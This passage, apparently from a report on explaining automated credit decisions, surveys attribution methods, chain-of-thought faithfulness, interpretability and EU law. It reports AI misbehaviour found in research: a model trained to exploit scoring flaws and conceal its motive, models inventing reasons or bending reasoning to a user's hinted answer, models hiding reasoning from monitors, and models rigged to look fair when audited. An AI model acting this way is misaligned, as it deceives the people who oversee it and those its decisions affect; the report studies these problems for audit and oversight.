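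Their first test replaces the model's learned parameters with random numbers, layer by layer, starting at the output. This destroys what the model has learned, so a map that depends on the model has to change. Plain gradients and GradCAM passed. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed because their maps stayed the same however many layers were random. With Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients between a blank baseline and the picture, the outline of a bird remained visible after much of the network was random, but the signs of the values no longer matched the original.

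The other test trains a model on shuffled labels, so it memorises its training pictures but can only guess on new ones. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of handwritten digits for such a model. Adebayo and colleagues found that its maps resemble the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without a trained model. Attributions for tabular data can have the same defect. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) found that SHAP explanations of a breast cancer classifier with 96% accuracy were hard to distinguish from those of the same classifier trained on random labels.

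Later work qualifies these results. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) describes a reformulated test, with several objects in one picture, that Guided Backpropagation passes, so a failure depends partly on the test pictures. Passing is not enough either, as *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) cites a comparison on chest X-rays in which seven saliency methods, including GradCAM, did significantly worse than radiologists. The comparison does not settle whether the methods or the model were at fault, because a map that highlights the wrong part of the lung may accurately show that the model relied on that part. The 2026 paper also argues that stability depends on the combination of model and method, which means that a supplier cannot rely on tests of the same method on another model.

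Even a faithful saliency map shows only which pixels were decisive, not how the model used them. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives the example of a dog photograph whose saliency maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look almost the same.

### When methods disagree

Practitioners often run several explanation methods on the same decision. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method, and 21 had often seen methods disagree. The paper also compares six methods on four datasets, including one of 1,000 German loan applicants. One of its measures is the overlap between the top features in two explanations. If each lists five features and they share three, their agreement is 0.6.

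The explanation methods often disagreed. On data about criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for several people. Disagreement was greater on text, where most pairs put fewer than one in ten of the top words in the same position. On images, LIME and a version of SHAP agreed closely when both worked with patches (a rank correlation of 0.90), but two gradient methods that worked with single pixels had a correlation near zero. When Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners conflicting explanations, in 86% of answers the practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

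Some of this disagreement is only apparent. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that many of these methods compute different quantities, so there is no reason to expect the same result. In the loan example, attributions of 40 and 20 do not contradict each other. The paper recommends first checking that both methods explain the same output with the same features, then comparing how they treat missing features. A single method can also give different results depending on its settings. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), a study of flood detection in radar images, examines how attributions shift with the baseline and with the way the method alters the image.

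Splitting the cases into groups can remove part of the disagreement. *GRANITE* (2026) traces the disagreement to feature interactions and correlated features, and searches for regions of the data where the explanations agree. In the penalty-points example, every method gives a late payment 0 points for applicants with a long credit history and 40 points for those with a short one. The lender gets conflicting numbers only if it compares people across the two groups.

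Correlated features are a harder problem. Suppose income and savings usually rise together, and a model can predict repayment equally well from either. One training run may produce a model that relies mostly on income, and the next a model that relies mostly on savings. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that in such cases no ranking of features can be faithful to each model, stay the same across equally good models, and decide which of any two features matters more. A lender can keep the ranking faithful and stable by declaring income and savings tied, but then it cannot name either as the main reason.

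The explanation can also depend on the type of model. Bordt and colleagues trained a linear model and a random forest, which combines many decision trees, on the same diabetes data. The two agreed on 94% of predictions, yet their SHAP explanations could differ even for patients who got the same prediction. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) also finds that attributions differ by model type when predictions agree. The reason given in a loan refusal letter may therefore depend on a choice of model that did not affect the decision.

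### What an attribution cannot reveal

Suppose another lender gives 50 points for a late payment, a short history, or both. The applicant again gets 50 points, and each factor again has a Shapley value of 20 against a clean file. Correcting the late payment would get the applicant the loan under the original rule, which requires both factors for a refusal, but not under the new rule, because the short history alone is enough for a refusal. The attributions are the same under both rules, so they can't show whether to advise the applicant to correct the late payment.

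Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a general result of this kind. It covers every method with two properties:

- Completeness: the values add up to the difference between the output and the average output for the baseline.
- Linearity: if the model merely adds up separate functions of single features, each feature's value depends only on its own function.

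SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both. Suppose somebody uses only such an attribution to decide whether raising income would raise or lower the score, or whether the model responds to income at all. Bilodeau and colleagues showed that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

where sensitivity is the guaranteed chance of detecting the behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the guaranteed chance of ruling it out when it is absent. A coin toss achieves 50% on both, so the attribution guarantees nothing better.

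The theorem rests on two assumptions. The feature must be able to vary continuously around the case, with some of the baseline outside that range. The type of model must also be flexible enough to combine any behaviour near the case with different, piecewise linear behaviour further away. Moderately large neural networks are flexible enough, but linear models are not, and most attribution methods work well for them. As stated, the theorem also does not cover models built from decision trees, whose scores change in steps, although the two lenders' rules show that the same confusion can arise with such models.

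A guarantee has to hold for every model of a given type, and real models could be easier to explain than the worst case. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained small neural networks on five tables of data, including credit approvals, and three sets of images. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tables, but no method did well on the images.

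Other researchers have constructed models for which SHAP gives a decisive feature no weight. *The Explanation Game* (2025) explains that the averages SHAP uses are affected by outputs for cases quite unlike the one in question. Suppose the original lender's model also gave 50 points to completely clean files, perhaps because it treats a spotless record as a sign of identity fraud. The late payment and the short history would then both have a Shapley value of 0 against a clean file, although removing either would still get this applicant the loan.

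Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) proved in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* that there are arbitrarily many such cases among yes-or-no classifiers, and that they also occur in models with smooth numerical outputs. This responds to the possible objection that the cases are artificial. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) reviews further results that confirm the flaws. These proofs establish that SHAP can mislead, but not how often it does so in lenders' credit models.

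As a reliable but less elegant alternative, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the inputs and rerunning the model until the question is answered. In their example, a checker tests whether a model responds to a 5% change in any of ten features. With about 20,000 runs, the checker detects a response in more than 90% of cases with no false alarms, provided that the output cannot change faster than a known rate.

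### Explanations from an interested party

Bordt and colleagues distinguish cooperative from adversarial settings. In a cooperative setting, such as a developer using LIME to find a fault, the person producing the explanation wants the truth. In an adversarial setting, such as a lender explaining a refusal to somebody who may sue, the lender has an interest in an explanation that nobody can contest. The lender also controls the type of model, the explanation method, its settings and the reference data, all of which shape the explanation. In one of their examples with two population groups, SHAP assigned nearly all the weight to one feature when the reference data came from the person's own group, and to a different feature when the data covered both groups. A lender can therefore get a convenient explanation without fraud by choosing among several defensible ones.

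A dishonest developer can also design a model to produce misleading explanations. LIME and SHAP test a model on artificial inputs, which often differ from real ones, so a model can discriminate against real people and still look harmless when tested. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) showed this in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* with models that judged real people purely by race or sex. In most cases, the explanations named an innocuous feature as the main reason.

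LIME and SHAP are still vulnerable to this kind of attack. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) repeated it in ten experiments on credit scoring and criminal justice. With one exception, LIME and SHAP ranked the sensitive feature first in no more than 5% of explanations. The paper's own explanation method withstood the attack but might not withstand others. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports a proof that a company can disguise an unfair model, even if the model's predictions are public, as long as the auditor relies on post-hoc explanations and does not inspect the model itself.

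Bordt and colleagues advise an examiner to ignore the supplied explanations and test the model directly. An examiner who can query the model to verify an explanation can also query it to test for discrimination. Like any audit, this testing does not tell a refused applicant why they were refused.

Bordt and colleagues also argue that a complicated model has no single true reason for a decision, which is only partly right. The penalty points example has three answers, but each is definite once somebody has fixed the question. After analysing eight tests of faithfulness, Shanklin and colleagues similarly conclude that the tests disagree mainly because an explanation can make different claims, and that its purpose can help to settle which claim to test. For example, a notice that names only the late payment passes a test that removes the named factor, because the score then drops from 50 to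 10. It fails a test that keeps only that factor, because a late payment alone does not lead to a refusal. A rule or a supervisor should decide which test counts, because leaving the choice to the lender would give it back much of the discretion that worried Bordt and colleagues.

### Models that people can read

Rudin proposes using models that people can read for high-stakes decisions, instead of explaining opaque ones. She argues that a post-hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that always matched the model could replace it. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong in a tenth of cases, and an applicant cannot know whether theirs is one of them.

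Rudin's main example is COMPAS, commercial software that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model to imitate COMPAS, found that its imitation depended on race, and accused COMPAS of the same. But COMPAS may use only age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. An imitation can therefore predict well and still rely on different factors from the original. She also points out that COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs, so if clerks mistype 1% of them, more than half of all forms contain an error. A model with three rules, based on age and the number of past crimes, predicts new arrests about as accurately.

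She calls it a myth that a readable model must be less accurate. She finds that simple and complex models usually perform about equally well on tables of meaningful data. In her work on failures in New York's electricity grid, the methods differed by at most 1%. Being able to read the models helped her team find mistakes in the data, which improved the predictions more than changing methods did.

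The most common objection to using readable models is that complex models are more accurate. Lundberg and Lee took this for granted for large modern datasets. The claim is easier to defend for images and text than for loan applications. Rudin conceded that some high-stakes use might require an opaque model but had not come across one. A lender can test the objection by training a readable model on the same data and measuring the difference in accuracy. A supervisor could reasonably ask for that comparison before accepting that a faithful explanation is impossible.

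Readable models also do not always help their users. Krishna and colleagues cite an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and others in which supposedly interpretable models made people worse at noticing and correcting a model's mistakes. Bordt and colleagues expect readable models to be harder to manipulate, but in 2022 they knew of no research that had tested this against a provider with something to hide. Readable models can also be hard to sell, since few customers would pay for each use of three rules they could apply themselves.

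The penalty-point model is fully readable, but it still allows three answers about the late payment. Because the model is readable, the lender can print the whole rule in the letter. The applicant then sees that removing either factor would be enough, and nobody has to divide the 40 points between them.

### How to check a supplied explanation

Someone who has only the refusal letter can check whether the late payment happened, but not whether it affected the decision. To check that, they need to run the logged input through the exact version of the model that made the decision. The lender should also disclose the explanation method and its settings, the output it explains (the score or the refusal), the baseline and any grouping of features. Some tests require the model's parameters and training data too.

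Before running anything, the checker should write the explanation down as a claim that can turn out false, such as "without the late payment, this applicant would have had fewer than 30 points". If the lender cannot state the claim or the baseline, the explanation has already failed. Otherwise the checker can run these tests:

| Test | What the checker does | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
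| Rerun | Scores the logged input with the logged version | The score differs from the one in the log |
| Removal | Replaces the named factors with baseline values, singly and together | The score hardly moves |
| Retention | Keeps the named factors and replaces all the others | The result is no longer a refusal |
| Omission | Replaces factors that the explanation leaves out | The score falls as much as it does for a named factor |
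| Sum | Adds up the SHAP values | The total differs from the gap between the score and the baseline |
| Repetition | Repeats the explanation with new random samples, other defensible baselines and a retrained model | The main reason changes |
| Randomisation | Explains a copy of the model with random parameters or one trained on shuffled labels | The explanation stays much the same |
| Hidden factor | Compares real applications that differ in sex or ethnicity but are otherwise similar | Outcomes differ, although the explanation gives that characteristic no weight |

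These failures have different consequences. If the rerun fails, the checker may have the wrong model, and the other results mean little. If the randomisation test fails, the lender should stop using the method for that model. A notice that names only the late payment passes the removal test but fails on retention and omission. It is incomplete rather than false, and the lender can correct it by also naming the short history. If the main reason changes on repetition, the lender should report a tie or state the baseline on which the ranking depends.

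The checker has to change factors together as well as singly. Under the rule that refuses people for a late payment or a short history, removing either one from the applicant's file leaves the score at 50, so a checker who stopped there would conclude that neither mattered. With 20 features and ten alternative values for each, testing every single change takes 200 runs and testing every pair takes 19,000, which is feasible for most scoring models. Testing every combination of three would take more than a million, so the checker should use what the features mean to choose which ones to test. The checker should discard any altered files that describe impossible people, because the model's behaviour on them reveals little about real applicants.

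The search for a hidden factor needs the most care, since a dishonest lender could set up the model to produce acceptable results only when it is being examined. The checker should use real past applications as far as possible and compare the model's outputs with the decisions in the log. The checker can also submit test applications through the lender's ordinary website, where the lender cannot easily tell them from genuine ones. The search is still necessary when ethnicity has been removed from the inputs, because the model may infer it from a postcode.

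## Explaining what a language model wrote

The lender's assistant is harder to explain than a scoring model because it reads free text, may write pages of reasoning, and then produces a letter. Feature attribution would have to divide the result among thousands of words, and it has the same limits as it does with a score. But unlike a scoring model, a language model can produce explanations in words.

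An investigator can ask the model why it wrote something, read the reasoning text that came before the output, or examine the calculations inside the model. The first two take little effort, but the model's answer or reasoning text may be false. Examining the calculations gets closer to the cause, but it is slow, gives an incomplete account, and requires access to the model's parameters.

### Asking the model

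Suppose the reviewer asks the assistant why it refused an application, and it replies that the applicant's debts are too high for their income. The model generates this reply the same way it generated the letter, one token at a time, from the text in its context. The reply may be what any sensible reader of the file would guess, even if the model never compared debts with income.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found a mismatch of this kind when they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, to add 36 and 59. It answered 95. When they asked how it got there, it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens.

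The researchers then traced the calculation inside the model and found two parallel paths. One path estimated the sum by adding something near 36 to something near 60, which gave about 92. The other found only the last digit, using a memorised table in which numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three other models and found that they also use a method quite unlike the schoolbook one, representing numbers as points on a spiral.

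Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how models learn. Claude learned to describe addition from human explanations of it. Training separately adjusted its parameters until its sums were correct, but nothing in either process makes the description match the calculation.

The false description is still a valid justification, because the schoolbook method does give 95 and anybody can check it. Likewise, if the lending policy caps debt at 40% of income and the applicant's debt is 55%, the assistant's reply justifies the loan refusal whether or not the ratio caused it. But if the cause was the applicant's postcode, the assistant might have approved somebody else with the same debts, and its reply would hide that.

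Training can also teach a model to leave out its reasons. Lindsey and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to exploit known flaws in how its answers were scored. The training also penalised the model for mentioning those flaws, and it did not disclose its motive when asked.

### Whether models can report their internal states

A model's self-reports can sometimes reflect its actual internal state. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Anthropic, October 2025) tested self-reports against a known internal state. The experimenters recorded the internal activity that goes with a concept, such as text in capital letters, and added it to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation. They asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models in the test, detected and named the concept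 in about 20% of trials at the most effective injection strength. It almost never reported an injected thought when there was none.

In a more worrying experiment from the same study, the researchers inserted an out-of-place word into the model's own answer and asked whether it had meant to write it. The model usually called the word an accident. If the researchers had also injected the matching concept into its earlier activity, it more often accepted the word as intended and made up a reason for it. The reply did depend on the model's internal state, but the reason it gave was false.

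Plunkett, Morris and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, studied a case closer to the lender's problem. They trained GPT-4o and a smaller version of it to choose between options such as flats or loans according to randomly drawn weights for each attribute. Nobody told the models the weights, but the models could report them fairly accurately. Further training in reporting made the reports more accurate, even for decisions that this training had not covered.

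In these experiments, the researchers planted the cause themselves, so they could compare it with the model's report. A lender has no known cause to compare with. The tested models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may report more accurately. But even if a model's reports are usually right, a refused applicant has no way to know whether the report on their own application is right.

### Reading the chain of thought

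A chain of thought is the reasoning text a language model writes before its answer. It may be better evidence of how the model reached that answer than a later explanation, because the model reads the text as it continues, so the text can influence the answer. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argue that sufficiently hard tasks require a chain of thought. A model can do only a limited number of successive steps for each token, so in a long calculation it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. They still call monitoring the chain of thought imperfect and fragile.

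Researchers test whether the text is faithful by planting a hint:

1. They ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. They ask the same question again and add a hint that points to a different answer.
3. If the model switches to the hinted answer, they treat the hint as the probable cause.
4. They check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

The test comes from Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023), *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one version, they showed GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 several worked examples in which the correct answer was always option A, and the models then tended to choose A on new questions. Biases of this kind lowered accuracy by as much as 36% across 13 reasoning tasks. The models wrote plausible arguments for their wrong answers, and only one of the 426 explanations the researchers read mentioned the bias. In a further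 test, models gave answers that fitted social stereotypes and justified them on other grounds, as a refused applicant might fear.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues repeated the test on models trained to reason at length. They used six kinds of hint, including a user's suggestion and an answer hidden in the question's metadata. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its chain of thought mentioned it 25% of the time on average, compared with 39% for DeepSeek R1. The chains that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

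Some answers change by chance, so the researchers have to correct for this. Suppose a model answers 1,000 four-option questions. After the hint, it switches to the hinted answer in 200 cases and to one of the two remaining options in another 40, or about 20 for each. Chance therefore explains about 20 of the 200 switches, and the hint explains about 180. If 45 chains mention the hint, the score is 45 out of 180, or 25%.

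At that rate, a factor's absence from the reasoning is weak evidence that it had no effect. Suppose a postcode influenced half of all refusals, and the assistant mentioned it in a quarter of those cases and never when it had no influence. If the reasoning for a refusal leaves out the postcode, the chance that it influenced the decision is still 43%, compared with 50% before reading the reasoning.

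These figures come from two models of early 2025 and from hints that are easy to use. A model needs no written steps to copy a suggested answer, so the test is weaker evidence about long calculations. Unfortunately, a lending decision can resemble the easy case, because a model can mark somebody down for a postcode without written steps, even if it may need them to check a complicated income history.

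### Faithful and invented reasoning

Lindsey and colleagues compared chains of thought with the calculations behind them in three cases. When Claude 3.5 Haiku had to find the square root of 0.64, it wrote that it was working from the square root of 64, and the trace of its calculation showed that it was.

The next problem required the cosine of 23,423, which the model could not calculate directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had none. The trace showed no sign of a real calculation, so the model was probably guessing.

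In the last case, the problem asked for five times that cosine, and the user claimed to have got 4. The model divided 4 by 5, wrote down 0.8 as the cosine, and multiplied it by 5 to get 4. The text looked like an independent calculation that confirmed the user's result. When the researchers suggested other answers, the model consistently reasoned its way to those instead.

A reviewer at the lender could create the same problem by accident. If she tells the assistant that an application looks risky and asks for its assessment, the assistant may start its reasoning from her conclusion. The lender can test for this by submitting the same file with the opposite remark and comparing the results.

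### Why written reasoning is becoming less complete

Developers and safety researchers mostly read chains of thought to catch misbehaviour, and they work fairly well for that purpose. *Monitoring Monitorability* (2026) found that reading them catches more than watching a model's actions alone, and that longer chains usually reveal more. The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, similarly says that the text may not reflect the internal computation perfectly but is often meaningfully correlated with it.

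Monitoring is easier than explaining, however. A monitor succeeds if one suspicious sentence in twenty pages prompts somebody to take a closer look. An explanation has to identify what caused this refusal, and if it leaves out the decisive factor, it fails even if the rest is true.

Both uses are becoming less reliable. The UK AI Security Institute's post *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. The institute doesn't think other methods can fully replace visible reasoning yet. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind the post, adds that some properties that make models monitorable are weakening faster than the institute expected.

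OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that models that predict text better after their initial training can also solve more without writing anything down, and that some changes in architecture have the same effect. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and training on text from other models can both increase a model's control over its chain of thought. OpenAI calls its measures of these abilities imperfect but concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their chains of thought.

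OpenAI was more comfortable in March 2026, when it called the models' poor control over their reasoning good news. Further training and longer reasoning seemed to reduce that control then. Anthropic has seen a similar trend in its own models. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning.

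Developers may be able to slow the decline. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an additional training stage that rewards a model when its reasoning text is informative about its output. This training helped three models whose reasoning had become less informative, for instance because earlier training had compressed it or the model had learned to get past a monitor. It also made unsafe answers easier to predict in models whose reasoning had not become less informative. But a text can predict an answer well without naming its cause. If every refusal came with the words "high debt", these words would predict refusals perfectly, even if the model based its refusals on the postcode.

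A badly drafted duty could make a model's chain of thought less useful to investigators. If a lender had to send every applicant the assistant's chain of thought, the assistant's supplier would have a reason to train the text to be polite, short and legally safe. A duty to store the original text and disclose it only to investigators would create less of this pressure, but still some.

### Tracing the computation

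Circuit tracing tries to find the cause inside the model. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Circuit Tracing*, developed the method, and Lindsey and colleagues applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku. It has to deal with the fact that a model's neurons, its small computing units, often seem to respond to several unrelated things. In outline, the researchers:

1. train a second, more readable model to imitate parts of the original. It uses "features" instead of neurons, many of which correspond to a recognisable concept such as Texas or a rhyme
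2. run a prompt and record which features are active
3. work backwards from one output token to find which features contributed to it, and draw the result as a graph
4. remove the minor contributions, and group and label the rest by hand
5. suppress or swap the main features in the original model and see whether its output changes as the graph predicts.

The last step is essential because the graph describes the imitation and is only a hypothesis about the original. For example, when Claude had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph led from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. The researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, and the model answered Sacramento. This is much stronger evidence than a written explanation, because the researchers changed the supposed cause and got the predicted effect.

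The method can also reveal a step that the text never mentions. In one medical example, the prompt described a pregnant patient with high blood pressure, and the model suggested asking about visual disturbances. Features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active although the word did not appear in the prompt. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model suggested a question that fitted a different diagnosis. Lindsey and colleagues warn that this textbook case does not show that such tools can replace medical experts.

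### Coverage and cost

Circuit tracing gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, they captured only a small fraction of what the model did. Their imitation of the model used 30 million features and still did not match it, so every graph of the model's computation contains "error nodes" for the part that nobody can interpret.

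The method also cannot show why the model used one sentence of an application and not another, because it takes as given how the model moves information between parts of a text. In the cosine problem, the researchers could not tell why the model used the user's answer. A graph also contains only features that were active. If an applicant asks why ten years of steady employment did not count in her favour, the answer may be that some feature stayed inactive, and the graph would not show it.

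Explaining each output takes a lot of work. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers needed a few hours to understand the graph for a prompt of a few dozen words. Each graph explains just one token, while a 300-word refusal letter has about 400, so an investigator would have to pick the few that express the decision. At three hours per letter, the 400 refusals that the lender's assistant drafts in a day would take 1,200 hours, or the working day of 150 analysts. If the success rate of one in four also held for loan files, about 100 applicants would get a useful result. Real loan files are much longer than those prompts, so 1,200 hours is probably too low an estimate for the methods of 2025. AI agents can now do part of the analysis, which should reduce the time needed, but nobody has shown that this makes it practical to trace every letter reliably.

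A lender that rents its model does not normally get the parameters, so an investigator needs the supplier's help. The supplier may also prefer a convenient result.

### Are single neurons readable after all?

Circuit tracing studies an imitation of the model because many researchers believe that single neurons mix unrelated concepts. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a network has more concepts to represent than neurons, so it stores several in each neuron. Late in 2026, several researchers challenged the belief that neurons mix concepts this way. If they are right, investigators could study a model directly and avoid the errors an imitation adds.

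In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the early evidence. That evidence came largely from InceptionV1, an image model whose last layer had almost no neurons that made sense. Later changes to the architecture, made for other reasons, left 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret, with the same model size and training data. As a working hypothesis, he estimates that about 90% of neurons in language models have one main job if positive and negative activity are counted separately.

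Anthropic's research programme for fellows produced similar results. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at both what activates a neuron and what the neuron adds to the output. One neuron in an open model from Meta is active both for a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely, which explains a combination that otherwise looks random. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

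A model made of readable parts may still be hard to explain because it has so many of them. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, describe neurons as sparse, meaning that only a few matter for any one token. In the model they tested, 320 of 4,096 neurons were enough to keep its predictions almost unchanged. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same criterion to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models grew, but the largest model needed about twenty times as many neurons for each token as the smallest. Shone and Dunlap similarly found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of these neurons are related to that fact.

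The findings are most useful to auditors at present. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap used neurons to find hidden behaviours that further training had added to open models. Neurons were usually worse than specially trained classifiers at detecting harmful text, but using them requires no labelled examples. An auditor could use the same approach to search the lender's assistant for neurons that respond to ethnicity or religion, then switch them off to see whether its refusals change.

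### Which explanations a duty could demand

| What a duty might demand | When it is realistic | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| The facts and the policy rule that support the output | For each output | A justification that people can check, but no proof of the cause |
| A rerun with the stated reason changed | For each serious decision | Evidence of whether that reason affected the result |
| The chain of thought | Storage for each output, interpretation in investigations | Leads to test |
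| Circuit tracing or an analysis of neurons | In investigations, with access to the parameters | A partial account of the cause, supported by experiments |
| A guarantee that the model's own explanation is faithful | Not at present | |
| A complete causal account of the text | Not at present | |

The assistant can draft a justification for each refusal, but an employee or ordinary software must be able to check it against the stored documents. The wording of the duty should use the term "justification", because a lender that presents the draft as the cause of the refusal is making a claim it has not tested.

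Rerunning the model can test whether a stated reason affected the decision, without access to the model's parameters. If the letter cites a missed payment, the lender can run the logged application with and without it, 20 times each because the answers can vary. If the assistant refuses 18 times with the missed payment and 3 times without it, the missed payment clearly mattered. If it refuses 18 times with it and 17 times without it, the letter probably gives the wrong reason, unless another factor would have been enough for a refusal by itself. Testing one reason takes 40 runs and testing ten facts singly takes 220, which is reasonable for a loan but too many for every sentence a chatbot writes. The lender also has to remove the fact everywhere it appears, since the missed payment may be in the credit report, the application and an email.

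Examining the model's internals makes sense after a serious incident or when reruns reveal a pattern that nobody can explain. Developers already do this. Lindsey reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-term aim of understanding models completely and now works more on investigating unwanted behaviour, including recent cybersecurity incidents. A duty could require a provider to preserve the model version, give investigators access under confidentiality and let them run their own experiments. It could not reasonably require investigators to find the cause, because tracing often fails.

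No one can currently certify that a chain of thought is complete, or fully explain why a model wrote a particular letter. A law that demanded either for each output would in effect ban language models for the decisions it covers, or encourage companies to present plausible text as fact. Legislators may well want such a ban for some decisions, but they should then say so openly.

Some proposals would instead have developers disclose how much of a model's reasoning may go unwritten. Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, wants companies to report regularly, with outside verification, how much complex reasoning their architectures allow outside the chain of thought. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) calls on all leading developers to follow OpenAI in publishing how their models' ability to work without written reasoning grows as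 the underlying models improve. A supervisor could use these figures to decide how much weight to give the reasoning texts in a lender's log and when to insist on reruns.

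## Giving an affected person an explanation under EU law

EU law gives the refused loan applicant two possible routes to an explanation. The GDPR covers decisions that a machine makes alone, and it already applies. Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions that a person bases on a high-risk system's output, but a private lender can probably still avoid it.

### The dispute over the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A company may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. When it relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest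 the decision. Under Article 15(1)(h), people can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" and for information about the significance and likely consequences of the processing.

Recital 71, part of the GDPR's preamble, mentions a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision", but neither article contains the word "explanation". In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that the GDPR contains no right to an explanation of an individual decision, because recitals are not binding and the legislators had left this right out of Article 22. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied the same year that information about the logic is meaningful only if it helps people to exercise their rights, including the right to contest a decision.

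Wachter's reading would let the lender tell the applicant only that its software considers payment records and the length of the credit history, while Selbst and Powles's would require it to say enough about this refusal for the applicant to dispute it. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) has since taken a position much closer to Selbst and Powles's.

### When a score is already a decision

An applicant first needs to know whom to ask. The SCHUFA judgment (C-634/21), CJEU (2023), concerns a woman who was refused a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA had passed on negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA for her data, it told her the score and outlined its methods, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions (paragraph 16).

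If SCHUFA had been right that it decided nothing, it would not have owed the applicant any information about the logic behind her score. The lender could not have explained it either, because lenders generally do not know how an agency calculates its scores (paragraph 63). The CJEU closed this gap by treating the score itself as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it (paragraph 73). It considered the word "decision" broad enough to include calculating a score (paragraph 46), and the effect on her significant because banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was low (paragraphs 48 and 49).

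The Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody objects (paragraph 52). SCHUFA therefore needed one of the exceptions. The Court left the German court to decide whether German law provided a valid one (paragraph 72).

A 2023 commentary on the legal blog Verfassungsblog points out that the outcome depended on the German court's factual finding about how heavily banks rely on the score. The Court of Justice set no threshold for when a bank draws strongly on it. A bank that refuses 970 of 1,000 low-scoring applicants clearly does, but one that refuses 550 after looking at their income and savings may not.

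The same reasoning could apply to the employee who approves 400 of the assistant's refusals a day. If the log shows that she overturned 12 of the 24,000 refusals she handled over 60 working days, an applicant can argue that the assistant in effect makes the decisions and that Article 22 applies despite her approval. The lender could reply that SCHUFA concerned a score from another company, and that its own employee takes part in every decision.

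### What the explanation must contain

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025) settled most of the dispute about what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract for 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told her only that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting" (paragraph 20). The information it sent her, including a score, even suggested that her credit standing was very good (paragraph 27).

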